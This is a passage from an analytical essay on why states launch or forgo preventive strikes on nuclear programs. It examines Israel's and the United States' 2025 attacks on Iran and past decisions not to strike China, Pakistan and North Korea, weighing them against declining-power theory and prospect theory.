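Israel still waited. According to The Jerusalem Post, Netanyahu's cabinet did not seriously consider hitting nuclear sites in response to Iran's first barrage, in April 2024. It considered doing so in October, but President Joe Biden opposed the idea, and Israel wanted American help in shooting down the missiles Iran would fire in response. Even after the 26 October raid left Iran's nuclear sites exposed, Hezbollah was still firing rockets at northern Israel hundreds of times a day, and Hamas held about a hundred hostages. Netanyahu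 preferred to deal with Hezbollah and Hamas first. He also expected Trump, who was about to take office, to be more willing to support an attack. Brewer likewise thinks American opposition restrained Israel in 2024 far more than fear of provoking Iran into building a bomb.

Israel had its first good chance to strike in October 2024, and a government desperate to avoid a looming loss might have taken it. But waiting carried little risk because Iran could not replace its air defenses in a few weeks. Over the following months, Israel's border grew quieter and a friendlier U.S. president took office. Barak also chose to wait in 2007, when he held out for a better plan.

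### Setting the date

Netanyahu said during the war that he had ordered the elimination of Iran's nuclear program in November 2024 and had planned to strike in late April, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu* (2025). The army had lists of targets but no campaign plan. The Jerusalem Post describes a ten-hour planning conference at the end of November and an office of about 120 soldiers and officers. In January the planners thought they might have to tell the government that the army could not win a war quickly and decisively. They had been looking for one vital point to attack. The campaign began to look possible when they planned to hit many points at once, and the plan was ready by April.

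By March, senior Israeli officials were saying privately that they had decided to strike by June at the latest, with or without the United States. One person familiar with the reasoning told the Post that Iran would have rebuilt its air defenses by the second half of the year. At the White House on 7 April, Netanyahu learned that Trump was opening direct talks with Iran. Netanyahu later gave operational reasons for missing the April date. Lerman and the BESA Center blamed American diplomacy for the delay, which seems more likely because the plans were ready.

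The talks were a reason to wait if they might succeed, but Israeli officials feared Trump might accept a deal that let Iran keep enriching uranium and mothball its best centrifuges instead of destroying them. Iran could then have a bomb later, which is the commitment problem again. But The Jerusalem Post points out that even a mediocre agreement could have given Israel more time. Danny Citrinowicz, who once ran the Iran desk in military intelligence research, thought Israel should have given diplomacy a chance. He said an agreement would have left fewer unknowns than a war that ended with nobody sure where the uranium was.

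Israel and the United States also used the talks as cover. Ilnai reports that from late May, Netanyahu's office fed journalists stories of a rift with Trump so that Iran would not expect an attack. Lerman thinks Trump sincerely preferred a deal, so he warns against concluding that the whole disagreement was staged.

### Two windows with one cause

Iran's progress gave Israel some reason to hurry. Besides enlarging its stockpile and researching weapons, Iran was moving equipment deeper underground, including to a new site at Natanz. The closest thing to a fixed deadline was October 2025, when the power to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran was due to lapse. The Jerusalem Post says this was probably the real deadline for Israel to act, but it was still four months away when Israel attacked.

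Iran's temporary weakness gave Israel a tighter deadline. Iran would rebuild its air defenses, and the general who ran American forces in the Middle East, a close partner in Israel's planning, was about to retire. The Mossad had also smuggled drones and missile launchers into Iran and could not hide them forever, although Israeli officials said the risk of discovery affected only which day they chose to attack.

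An Israeli official told the Post that there had never been a better time to attack, but that opportunity alone would not have been enough and Israel acted because it had no alternative. The order of events suggests that opportunity mattered more than he allowed. The worrying research came to light in early 2024, but Israel did not start planning this campaign until that autumn, after it had beaten Hezbollah. Iran's uranium stock grew by half between February and May 2025, but by then Israeli leaders had already decided to strike by June. Shih and colleagues found that Israel did not base the decision on new evidence that Iran was rushing to build a bomb.

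Israel's victories in 2024 made an attack on Iran easier, but they also gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. Iran had relied on its allies, its missiles and its ability to build a bomb to deter its enemies. As the allies and missiles failed, Brewer argues, its leaders relied more on the nuclear option and quietly shortened the time they would need to build a weapon. Netanyahu said he had foreseen this when he gave his order in November 2024. A rational government could treat both developments as reasons to strike soon, but it could not honestly claim that its own actions had nothing to do with Iran's progress.

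### The missile force

Israeli leaders also worried about Iran's conventional missiles. Before the war, ministers approved a document whose aims included severely damaging the missile project and weakening uranium enrichment, according to Shehadeh's *War goals extend beyond nukes?* (2025). Leaked transcripts in Iran International's *Israel weighed killing Khamenei in secret war plans* (2025) show that Netanyahu told the security cabinet on 12 June that Iran was close to becoming the world's second-biggest missile power.

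The numbers Netanyahu used in public are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. After the October 2024 strikes, Israel announced that it had cut Iran's output from 14 missiles a week to one, and that recovery would take a year or two. By June, Netanyahu was warning that Iran could have tens of thousands of missiles within three years. Lerman puts the rate behind that warning at about 300 a month, which is five times the output before the October strikes but would still yield fewer than 11,000 missiles in three years. Israeli intelligence forecast a smaller increase, saying Iran could double its production by the end of 2025. Doubling the rate from before the strikes would give about 120 a month.

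Even the modest forecast gave Israel a reason to act early. More missiles would mean more Israeli deaths in any later war, and they would also protect the nuclear program by making it more dangerous to attack. As Levy noted, states often live with such gradual shifts, so the missiles probably mattered most in 2025 because they made an early strike on the nuclear sites look less dangerous than a later one.

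### Twelve days of war

About 200 Israeli fighter aircraft took part in the first attacks and hit more than 100 targets, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). The targets included air defenses, missile sites, the enrichment plant at Natanz and people in the nuclear program. Israeli planners had concluded that weapons research was the hardest part of the program to bomb, because it needs only small laboratories and consists mostly of knowledge. They had also seen that killing one leading scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a few years earlier had not stopped the work. This time they chose the people they believed were essential to the program and attacked them simultaneously in their homes.

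The Institute for Science and International Security examined eleven of the scientists Israel targeted. Their average age was 60. Six were experts in explosives or in detonating them at many points at once, and four knew about the devices that supply the first neutrons in a nuclear explosion. Israel also killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and the head of the Guards' air force. ProPublica reported that Israel lured commanders to a bunker with a fake message and then bombed it. The idea came from the killing of Hezbollah's leaders the year before.

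Israel's aims widened during the war. The cabinet document mentioned pushing Iran toward a settlement with Washington. According to the leaked account, Netanyahu listed killing Khamenei among the goals on 14 June, and ministers discussed how to destabilize Iran's government. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later.

Israel's losses were much lighter than it expected. The cabinet document forecast between 800 and 4,000 Israeli deaths, depending on how long the war lasted and how many Iranian launchers the air force could destroy. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 1,100 drones, which killed 31 people in Israel and wounded over 3,000. More than 1,100 Iranians died. The Israeli air force commander had been prepared to lose a few planes but lost none, and Israel controlled the skies as far as Tehran within 36 hours. It destroyed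 around half of Iran's 3,000 missiles and four-fifths of its launchers. The war still cost Israel an estimated $12 billion in direct losses, according to L'Orient Today's *Israel incurs $12 billion in direct losses from 12-day war with Iran*.

### Did Netanyahu do it to save his government?

The day before the attack, Netanyahu's coalition was close to collapse. Its ultra-Orthodox parties were threatening to bring it down over a law on drafting their young men into the army. Israel National News, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that on 9 June Netanyahu told the ultra-Orthodox lawmaker Moshe Gafni about the coming strike, even though Gafni had no security clearance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu shared top-secret Iran strike details with MK Gafni*, he did so to stop Gafni from supporting a bill for early elections.

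Netanyahu used the strike to keep his government from falling that week, but that doesn't mean he ordered it for that reason. Preparations had been under way for seven months, the strike was originally planned for April, and the end of Trump's 60-day deadline explains the June timing at least as well as coalition politics does. The Jerusalem Post judged that the help with his coalition was probably only an added benefit.

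Most Israelis took a similar view at the time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Domestic Response to Operation “Rising Lion”* (2025) reports a survey in which only 18 percent thought the decision mainly political, whereas 54 percent had said this about the renewed fighting in Gaza that spring. But the Israel Democracy Institute's *Flash Survey* (2025) found that two-thirds of Jewish respondents believed Netanyahu acted mainly for security reasons, while two-thirds of Arab respondents believed the opposite. Polls taken under missile fire are weak evidence of a prime minister's motives. If Netanyahu hoped the attack would bring him lasting popularity, it did not, and trust in him soon fell back to its earlier level.

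Politics may have mattered more by changing who took part in the decision. In 2024 two cautious former army chiefs, Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot, left the government, and in November Netanyahu fired his defense minister, Yoav Gallant, who had come to favor staying close to Washington. The Jerusalem Post counts the loss of these moderating voices among the biggest changes between October 2024 and June 2025. Neither declining-power theory nor prospect theory does much to account for this factor. Most of the remaining security establishment supported the attack, so Netanyahu did not have to overrule his security chiefs as he would have in 2010.

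### Did Israel gamble?

The timing fits declining-power theory well. Israel had feared an Iranian bomb for decades but had held back when Hezbollah and Iran's air defenses made an attack dangerous. It attacked after those risks had fallen and before they could rise again. Prospect theory explains this pattern less well, because the bad news about weapons research came first and Israel waited months to attack.

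Netanyahu's statements give prospect theory better support. In his speech on 13 June, he compared inaction to the appeasement of Hitler and warned of a "nuclear Holocaust". The day before, he had privately told ministers, "If we don't act, we simply won't be here." That remark describes waiting as a certain and total loss, but he made it months after the decision, while asking his cabinet for approval. It reached the public through a leak to a television channel that was about to broadcast an interview with him.

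Another possible source of risk-taking is the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which Brewer thinks changed Israel's tolerance for risk. Lerman writes that Netanyahu saw the war as a chance to redeem his record. A leader trying to get back to where he stood before a disaster should be unusually willing to gamble, and boldest at the start. Yet The Jerusalem Post describes Netanyahu as one of the most hesitant members of the government about using force in October 2023. He grew bolder as Israel won, which suggests he was learning from success, or perhaps becoming overconfident.

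The forecast of up to 4,000 Israeli deaths is weak evidence that the attack was a gamble, because ministers believed they faced a much larger danger. If an Iranian nuclear attack would kill a million Israelis, a war that kills 4,000 is worthwhile, counting only Israeli lives, if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Fordow, Iran's best-protected enrichment plant, is better evidence of a gamble. An official reminded ministers that only an American attack could destroy it, and Israel had no American promise to make one. Trump had spent the spring asking Israel to wait, and Lerman writes that Israeli leaders had come to think he would probably not use force even if the talks failed. If so, they started a war to stop Iran's nuclear program while expecting to leave Fordow standing. They could still hope to kill the scientists and cripple the missile force.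 According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Strikes Iran*, Netanyahu also told his ministers that later negotiations would take place "in a different reality". Those gains might have justified the war on their own, but Israel was relying on Trump to stop the nuclear program itself.

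## Why did the United States join the attack on Iran?

When Netanyahu visited the White House in April, he asked Trump for the American bomb built to reach the Fordow plant. Trump refused because he wanted to try diplomacy first. Eleven weeks later, American bombers dropped twelve of those bombs on the plant. Israel's reasons for attacking do not explain Trump's decision, because Iran could kill American troops in the Middle East but could not threaten the survival of the United States.

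### From talks to a strike order

The New York Times interviewed two dozen American, Israeli and Gulf officials for an account that the NZ Herald reprinted. It reports that in February Netanyahu told Trump that diplomacy would work only if backed by a credible threat of attack, and that Trump agreed. By mid-February General Michael Erik Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, had worked out three options with the Israelis. The United States could provide refueling and intelligence for an Israeli attack, join an attack as a partner, or lead one with Israel in support.

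Trump wrote to Khamenei that he wanted a deal, not a war, but he never ruled out force. When Time interviewers asked him on 22 April whether Netanyahu might drag him into a war, he said he might go in "very willingly" if the talks failed, according to JTA (2025).

In late May American intelligence agencies concluded that Israel would soon attack with or without American help, and Trump warned Netanyahu against it in a tense phone call. On 4 June Khamenei rejected an American proposal that would eventually have ended all Iranian enrichment. Four days later, at Camp David, CIA director John Ratcliffe told Trump that an Israeli attack was highly likely. Netanyahu confirmed it by phone the next day, and Trump told his advisers, "I think we might have to help him." Ynet's *Days before the Iran strike*, citing NBC News, reports that Trump tacitly approved the attack and authorized limited American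 support.

Trump kept his distance in public at first, and on the night of the attack Rubio issued a statement dissociating the United States from it. By morning Fox News was celebrating Israel's success, and Trump was phoning reporters, calling the operation excellent and hinting that he had played a part. The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025) reports that on 14 June, the second day of the war, Trump told an adviser he was leaning toward bombing Fordow.

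Trump was still looking for a deal. According to Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025), he worked with Turkey's president to set up a meeting in Istanbul, and was ready to send Vice President JD Vance or go himself. The plan collapsed on 16 June. Khamenei was hiding from assassins, and nobody could reach him for approval of the talks. Israeli bombing also made it too dangerous for Iranian officials to leave the country. The attack had made it hard for Iran to reply, although Netanyahu had argued that the threat of one would help diplomacy.

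The Times found that Trump had largely made up his mind by 17 June. On 19 June his press secretary announced that he would decide "within the next two weeks", which was mostly a ruse. He ordered the mission on the afternoon of 20 June and gave the final go-ahead on Saturday 21 June, as the bombers neared the point where they would go silent. Axios notes that Trump's aides work hard to portray him as in total command, so some of what they described as deception may have been real hesitation. Officials insisted that he would have called off the bombers if Iran had offered an opening.

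### What only the United States could hit

Israel estimates that Iran's Fordow enrichment plant lies as much as 90 meters underground. Inspectors had found uranium there enriched to 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade. The American bomb built to reach the centrifuges, the GBU-57, weighs 30,000 pounds. Israel could not have used the bomb even if the United States had lent it a few, because it has no heavy bomber to carry them, a munitions specialist explained in Michigan Public's *The U.S. could use 'bunker buster' bombs in Iran* (2025).

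Israeli officials feared that if Fordow survived the war, so would the nuclear program, according to Axios' *Trump presses aides on whether bunker-buster plan to bomb Iran will work* (2025). They told the Americans they might "do it with humans", meaning send commandos into the mountain with explosives, as Israel had done on a smaller scale at an underground missile factory in Syria in September 2024. This was a real option, and mentioning it also reminded Trump that Israel might try something much riskier if he refused to bomb the site.

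The Pentagon had long been preparing to attack Fordow. Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025) is a transcript of a 26 June briefing at which General Dan Caine described that work. He said that an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's authority on buried targets, began studying Fordow in 2009. The officer and a colleague realized that no American weapon could destroy it, and they helped industry develop one.

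Some of the most serious doubts about the bomb came from the same agency. The Irish Times' *Trump caution on US involvement linked to doubts about ‘bunker buster’ bomb* (2025) describes a briefing in which defense officials heard that GBU-57s would collapse the tunnels but not reach deep enough to destroy the plant. Destroying it completely might require a tactical nuclear weapon, which Trump was not considering. Randy Manner, a retired general and former deputy director of the agency, thought an attack might set the program back six months to a year.

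### Who argued against it

Nobody on Trump's senior team tried to restrain him as some of his first-term advisers had. Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth deferred to him. Vance warned repeatedly about getting drawn into a war to overthrow Iran's government, but on 17 June he publicly defended Trump's right to take further action. Gabbard missed the Camp David meeting because she was on National Guard duty. Trump said "I don't care what she said" when a reporter reminded him of her testimony that Iran was not building a bomb.

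The open opposition came from Trump's supporters outside the government, such as the podcaster Tucker Carlson and the former Trump aide Steve Bannon, who wanted the United States to stay out. But the radio host Mark Levin had urged a hard line over lunch at the White House on 4 June, and guests on Fox News pressed Trump to do more. Polls showed that most Americans did not want a war with Iran and that most did not want Iran to have a nuclear weapon, so both sides could cite them.

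Skeptics warned Trump of higher oil prices, civil war in Iran, large numbers of refugees, and retaliation that could pull the United States into a long conflict. He listened to them until about 19 June. By then several had given up on preventing the strike and were trying to stop it from growing into a campaign for regime change. They may have somewhat influenced its scope, although Trump was already telling advisers that the target should be the nuclear sites and not the government.

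### The operation

Caine and Hegseth described the attack a few hours later at a press conference transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Seven B-2 bombers flew east from the United States for 18 hours while others flew west over the Pacific as decoys. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. From 2:10 a.m. Iranian time the bombers dropped fourteen GBU-57s, which nobody had used in combat before. The strikes hit all three sites within 25 minutes.

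The United States dropped twelve of the bombs on Fordow, six at each of two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete in the days before the strike. The first bomb at each shaft was meant to break the concrete, and the next four were meant to fall through the opening and explode inside the plant. The sixth was a backup. The other two bombs hit Natanz.

More than 125 aircraft took part. Iran's fighters stayed on the ground, and the Americans detected no shots fired at the bombers. Caine said his forces had taken advantage of Israel's "preparatory work" when they chose their route.

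In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Iran*, Trump (2025) justified the strike on the grounds of American national interests and the collective self-defense of Israel. He did not claim in the letter that Iran was about to attack the United States. On the night of the strike, Trump announced that the targeted plants had been obliterated, but US intelligence agencies were soon arguing about whether that was true.

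### Iran hits Al Udeid

During the strike, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, told Iran's foreign minister that it was a one-off, limited to the nuclear program. Trump publicly threatened far greater force if Iran retaliated. Unlike Assad in 2007, Iran's leaders could not hide the attack, because Trump had announced it on television. They needed a response that looked like retaliation but was limited enough for Trump to ignore.

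On 23 June Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar that houses the forward headquarters of American forces in the region. Caine said warnings of an attack had arrived that morning and most people had already moved off the base. About 44 American soldiers stayed to operate two Patriot missile batteries, and they and Qatari crews shot down most of the missiles. Trump said nobody was hurt and thanked Iran for giving early notice. Within hours he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran.

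Iran's retaliation therefore did the United States about as little harm as anyone could have hoped. The skeptics' forecasts may still have been sensible, because Iran's restraint depended partly on Witkoff's message and on Trump's willingness to stop. The United States attacked Iran again in 2026. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) describes how Netanyahu pressed for months for a larger American assault before Trump approved that war.

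### Israel's fear or America's opportunity?

One explanation is that Trump fought a preventive war on Israel's behalf. He shared Netanyahu's view that Iran was an existential threat to Israel. In his address after the strike, he told Israelis that the two countries had gone a long way toward erasing that threat (Associated Press, 2025). But the nuclear program had not changed enough since April to explain why he changed his mind. The Times found that senior American officials knew of no new intelligence that Iran was rushing to build a bomb. Axios reported new CIA assessments of Iran's progress, though doubts remained about whether Iran had decided to build one.

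Israel's attack changed much more. In April, the United States could leave Fordow alone and keep negotiating with a government that had not chosen to build a weapon. After 13 June, leaving Fordow alone meant that Iran would keep an enrichment plant when it had just lost its top commanders and had a stronger motive to build a weapon. Trump's team had worried that spring about what would follow if Israel attacked and failed to destroy every site. Declining-power theory can explain the American strike as a response to this danger, but the shift in power that the United States feared came largely from its ally's war.

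Israel had also made a strike less dangerous by destroying Iranian radars and many of Iran's missiles. In the earlier example of the strike test, a raid that delayed the program by two years failed because its benefit was 14 and its cost was 20. If such damage to the enemy's defenses lowers the cost to 10, the same raid passes. Trump's advisers told Axios that Israel's success against the air defenses had "created a window to act", and his interest in joining grew within hours of that success. This explains the timing of the American attack better than anything Iran did, but it doesn't explain why Trump wanted Fordow destroyed, since he had cared about that beforehand.

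Netanyahu probably counted on all this. Trump had told an ally earlier in the year that Netanyahu was trying to drag him into a war. The Jerusalem Post reported that Netanyahu and his adviser Ron Dermer spent about a week persuading Trump to strike, and talked him into hitting other sites besides Fordow. Still, similar pressure had failed in April, and Bush had resisted it in 2007, when Israel could destroy the target alone. In 2025 Trump knew that Israel probably could not. Netanyahu influenced Trump most by starting the war, because that made not striking a worse option. Trump then limited his part to one night and pushed both sides into a ceasefire, which makes it unlikely that he had lost control of the decision.

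### Was Trump afraid of a loss?

Concern for his credibility may also have made it harder for Trump to back out of attacking Iran, but it probably wasn't what first moved him toward an attack. Margalit argued during the war, in *Behind Trump's sudden shift on Iran*, that Trump was really choosing between looking like a man who made empty threats and one who followed through. Hegseth encouraged that reading after the strike, saying that when Trump gave Iran 60 days he meant 60 days, and that American deterrence was back. But a defense secretary would say this whatever the motive had been. Trump's loudest threat, his demand for Iran's unconditional surrender, came on 17 June, three days after he had told an adviser he was leaning toward bombing Fordow. He had also backed down before, when he canceled strikes on Iran at the last minute in 2019.

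Trump did meet one condition for the gamble that prospect theory predicts, because an Iranian bomb would have counted as a loss for him. Unlike some of his supporters, he had never accepted that the United States could live with a nuclear-armed Iran. He also made the loss sound near when he said on 17 June that Iran was "very close" to having a bomb, a remark The Cipher Brief notes.

Trump's questions to his advisers suggest the opposite. He kept asking whether the bomb would work and whether a strike would lead to a long war, and he suggested that attacking made sense only if Fordow's destruction was guaranteed. In the earlier worked example, a leader facing a sure loss is willing to strike with about a 33 percent chance of success, while a leader who has accepted the rival's bomb, and so counts success as a gain, needs about 77 percent. Trump's demand for a guarantee looks much more like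 the second attitude, as does his interest in how Israel's attack was "playing" and in claiming some of the credit. A president who simply expected a failed strike to be very damaging would also want good odds, so this evidence doesn't prove that Trump was thinking about gains, but it gives little reason to believe he was desperate.

The main doubt is how likely Trump thought the strike was to succeed. Fortune (2025) reports that intelligence officials had warned beforehand that Fordow's underground halls might survive. If Trump believed them, he ordered the strike knowing it might fail. But an American official told Axios that the military had assured Trump it was certain to work, and no public evidence shows that he went ahead expecting it to fail.

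## Why were most nuclear programs never bombed?

The bombed programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran are exceptions. The Soviet Union, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons without another state bombing their plants first, although enemies of several of them seriously considered it. Explaining what causes preventive strikes requires studying the decisions not to strike as well.

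Choosing cases by their outcome causes selection bias, so studying only the strikes that happened cannot show why leaders attacked. Suppose a historian studies four strikes and finds that all four leaders saw the rival's bomb as an intolerable loss. Whether this supports prospect theory depends on the leaders who could have struck and did not. If there were 20 of them and all felt the same dread, then 4 of 24 fearful leaders attacked, and dread does not distinguish the attackers from the rest. If only ten of the 20 felt it, then 4 of 14 fearful leaders attacked and none of the ten calm ones did, so dread looks important. The four strikes are the same in both versions. Declining-power theory has the same problem, because an approaching shift in power also preceded many bombs that nobody tried to stop.

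### Counting attacks and near-attacks

To get around this problem, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that had no nuclear weapons at the time. They count a state's use of force against facilities related to a weapons program as an attack if it was meant to delay a bomb, whether in war or peacetime.

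They found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann explains in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that leaders who have fought a country find it easier to imagine that country using a bomb on them. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, for example, partly because the two had never fought a major war. Fuhrmann adds that leaders expect autocrats to behave less predictably because few institutions restrain them. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, considered building a bomb or built one.

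The estimated coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the original data and code, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalog of replications. The estimate is hard to reconcile with an effect of zero (p = 0.005), but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Rerunning the code also does not test whether the cases were coded correctly.

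Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and concern about international condemnation did not seem to matter either. If so, the cost part of the strike test has little influence on what governments do. Yet Fuhrmann also writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military costs too high. He acknowledges in a note that many of the factors he discusses under feasibility and cost were statistically insignificant.

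Both claims could be true. Fear of retaliation probably matters most after a government has begun to consider a strike, when officials study the plan, see what retaliation it might provoke and drop it. If a data set counts considered strikes together with real ones, such a case looks like evidence that fear of retaliation did not deter. Counting only real attacks avoids this problem, but many of those took place during wars, when the attacker had much less additional retaliation to fear. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991.

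Near-attacks are also hard to count because governments hide them. President John F. Kennedy's interest in attacking China's program was not publicly documented until 1988, and his former national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, dismissed it that year as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Files declassified later revealed contingency plans. Less open governments have probably considered and rejected strikes that no researcher knows about, so the data likely undercount the times governments decided not to attack.

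### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

Kennedy spoke of a Chinese bomb much as Israeli leaders later spoke of Iraq's. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes an adviser's recollection that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Bundy told the head of the CIA that the president considered the prospect intolerable.

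In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban. The list included sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In a covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic. He thought China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it, and that if the United States acted alone, China would probably retaliate and the conflict could spread. Soviet cooperation, he thought, might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in.

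Officials therefore looked for a partner or a way to make an attack look accidental. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry about a White House meeting that June, including a passage on such a "drop" that the official published record omits. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

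In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men that far inland without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

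A strike on China's program was less likely to succeed than Kennedy knew. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. In late 1963 a Taiwanese crew tried to fly a spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou to check whether the reactor was hot and therefore off limits. China made its first bomb from highly enriched uranium produced at Lanzhou, in a plant that American officials thought was too small for the job. An attack aimed mainly at Baotou would have missed the material for the bomb.

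Meanwhile a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, estimated in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would shift power only slightly. He concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. The United States also had thousands of nuclear weapons, and Levy expects less preventive force when a declining state has other ways to protect itself. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, judges that calm forecasts like Johnson's, from State Department intelligence and the RAND Corporation, proved more accurate than the Pentagon's alarming one.

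Robert Johnson also doubted that the effects of a strike would last. In a June 1964 paper, he warned that the United States could not be sure of destroying everything and that China could rebuild (summarized in Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). A study published by the National Security Archive found that only a fairly heavy conventional air attack would force China to start over almost from nothing.

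Bundy was still tempted in 1964, when he wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But on 15 September, he and President Lyndon Johnson's other senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack, though they still hoped for joint action with Moscow. Johnson was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its bomb a month later. Because Johnson had turned down a strike before the test, gradual acceptance of a loss that had already happened cannot explain his decision.

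### Did the change of president matter?

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark thinks that who was president affected whether the United States considered using force against China's nuclear program. *Article Review 91* (Volpe 2018) describes her 2017 study, which compares Kennedy and Johnson because they faced the same program within a short time of each other. The study counts a president as having considered force only if he put part of the national security bureaucracy to work on it and asked for feasibility studies. By this standard, Kennedy considered force and Johnson did not.

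Whitlark attributes Kennedy's and Johnson's different approaches to China's nuclear program to beliefs they already held when they took office. In her theory, a leader rules out force only if he believes both that nuclear weapons generally make states more cautious and that this particular rival can be deterred. Kennedy expected the spread of nuclear weapons to bring accidents and further proliferation, and he doubted that anyone could deter Mao Zedong. Johnson had more faith in deterrence. *All options on the table* (Whitlark 2021) extends the comparison to three later presidents and several Israeli prime ministers, including Begin.

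Volpe admires the study but finds gaps in it. Johnson did not need to order feasibility studies because he already had the ones Kennedy had ordered. He may have read them and decided it was too late. After the Chinese test, a committee he appointed examined both military attack and sabotage. Volpe adds that American policymakers have rarely been optimistic about proliferation, so optimism can hardly explain why strikes are rare. George H. W. Bush's administration ruled out force against North Korea to protect diplomacy, even though several of its officials, including Cheney, were deeply worried about proliferation.

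Whitlark also lists George W. Bush as not having considered force against Syria, which is hard to accept. In 2007 the CIA examined several ways to destroy Syria's reactor, and Bush wrote in his memoir, as quoted by Fuhrmann, that bombing it "would be straightforward" militarily.

Other things also changed between Kennedy's presidency and Johnson's. By September 1964 Khrushchev had refused to help, the air attack had turned out to need a very large force, and Robert Johnson's studies had circulated. Still, beliefs about deterrence probably affected the decision. They are easy to include in the strike test, because a leader who trusts deterrence expects less harm per year from a nuclear rival. He can therefore decline to strike even if he has the same attitude to risk as a leader who attacks.

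### Pakistan and North Korea

A Pakistani bomb threatened a much larger shift in the balance of power for India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and had the bigger army. A nuclear-armed Pakistan would offset both advantages. Fuhrmann reports that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi tried in 1982 and 1984 to arrange a joint operation with Israel against Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, as did her son Rajiv in 1986–87. Indira Gandhi approved a plan but called it off at the last minute.

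Kahuta was a single plant at the center of Pakistan's program, so poor odds were probably not the main obstacle, and retaliation was a more serious one. Pakistani officials considered attacking India's nuclear installations in 1984, and Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid could well have led to war. India also worried that other countries would condemn it, which seems to conflict with the finding that condemnation has no influence, though officials may have found that fear easier to admit than fear of Pakistan. Israel had never fought a war with Pakistan, so it had less reason to take the risk.

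Fuhrmann does not quote Indira or Rajiv Gandhi on living with a Pakistani bomb, so the case is poor evidence about framing. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

The North Korean crisis began when international inspectors found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants. North Korea rejected special inspections and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A North Korean bomb would endanger South Korea and Japan, both American allies, more than the United States. The important plants stood together at Yongbyon, which made them a good target, and South Korea had considered raiding them in 1991. But Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, so even a successful raid could have led to enormous losses.

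William Perry, the American defense secretary in 1994, wrote that the administration was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program. This sounds like the gamble that prospect theory predicts, although he wrote it eight years afterwards. Washington never had to decide whether to take that risk. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and that autumn North Korea agreed to stay in the treaty in return for power reactors that were harder to use for weapons. The agreement made the loss uncertain again and required much less sacrifice than war, and both theories predict that a leader would accept it.

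The 1994 nuclear deal with North Korea later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Volpe notes that by November 2017 the Pentagon was telling members of Congress it would take a ground invasion to find and destroy the whole weapons program.

### Netanyahu in 2012

Israel's debate over Iran in 2010–12 is the most useful comparison, because the same prime minister later chose to strike. In March 2012, Netanyahu said that "none of us can afford to wait much longer" and that he would never let his people live "in the shadow of annihilation" (quoted in Fuhrmann). He used much the same language in 2025. Tamir Pardo, who headed the Mossad in 2012, disagreed, arguing that a nuclear-armed Iran would not necessarily threaten Israel's existence.

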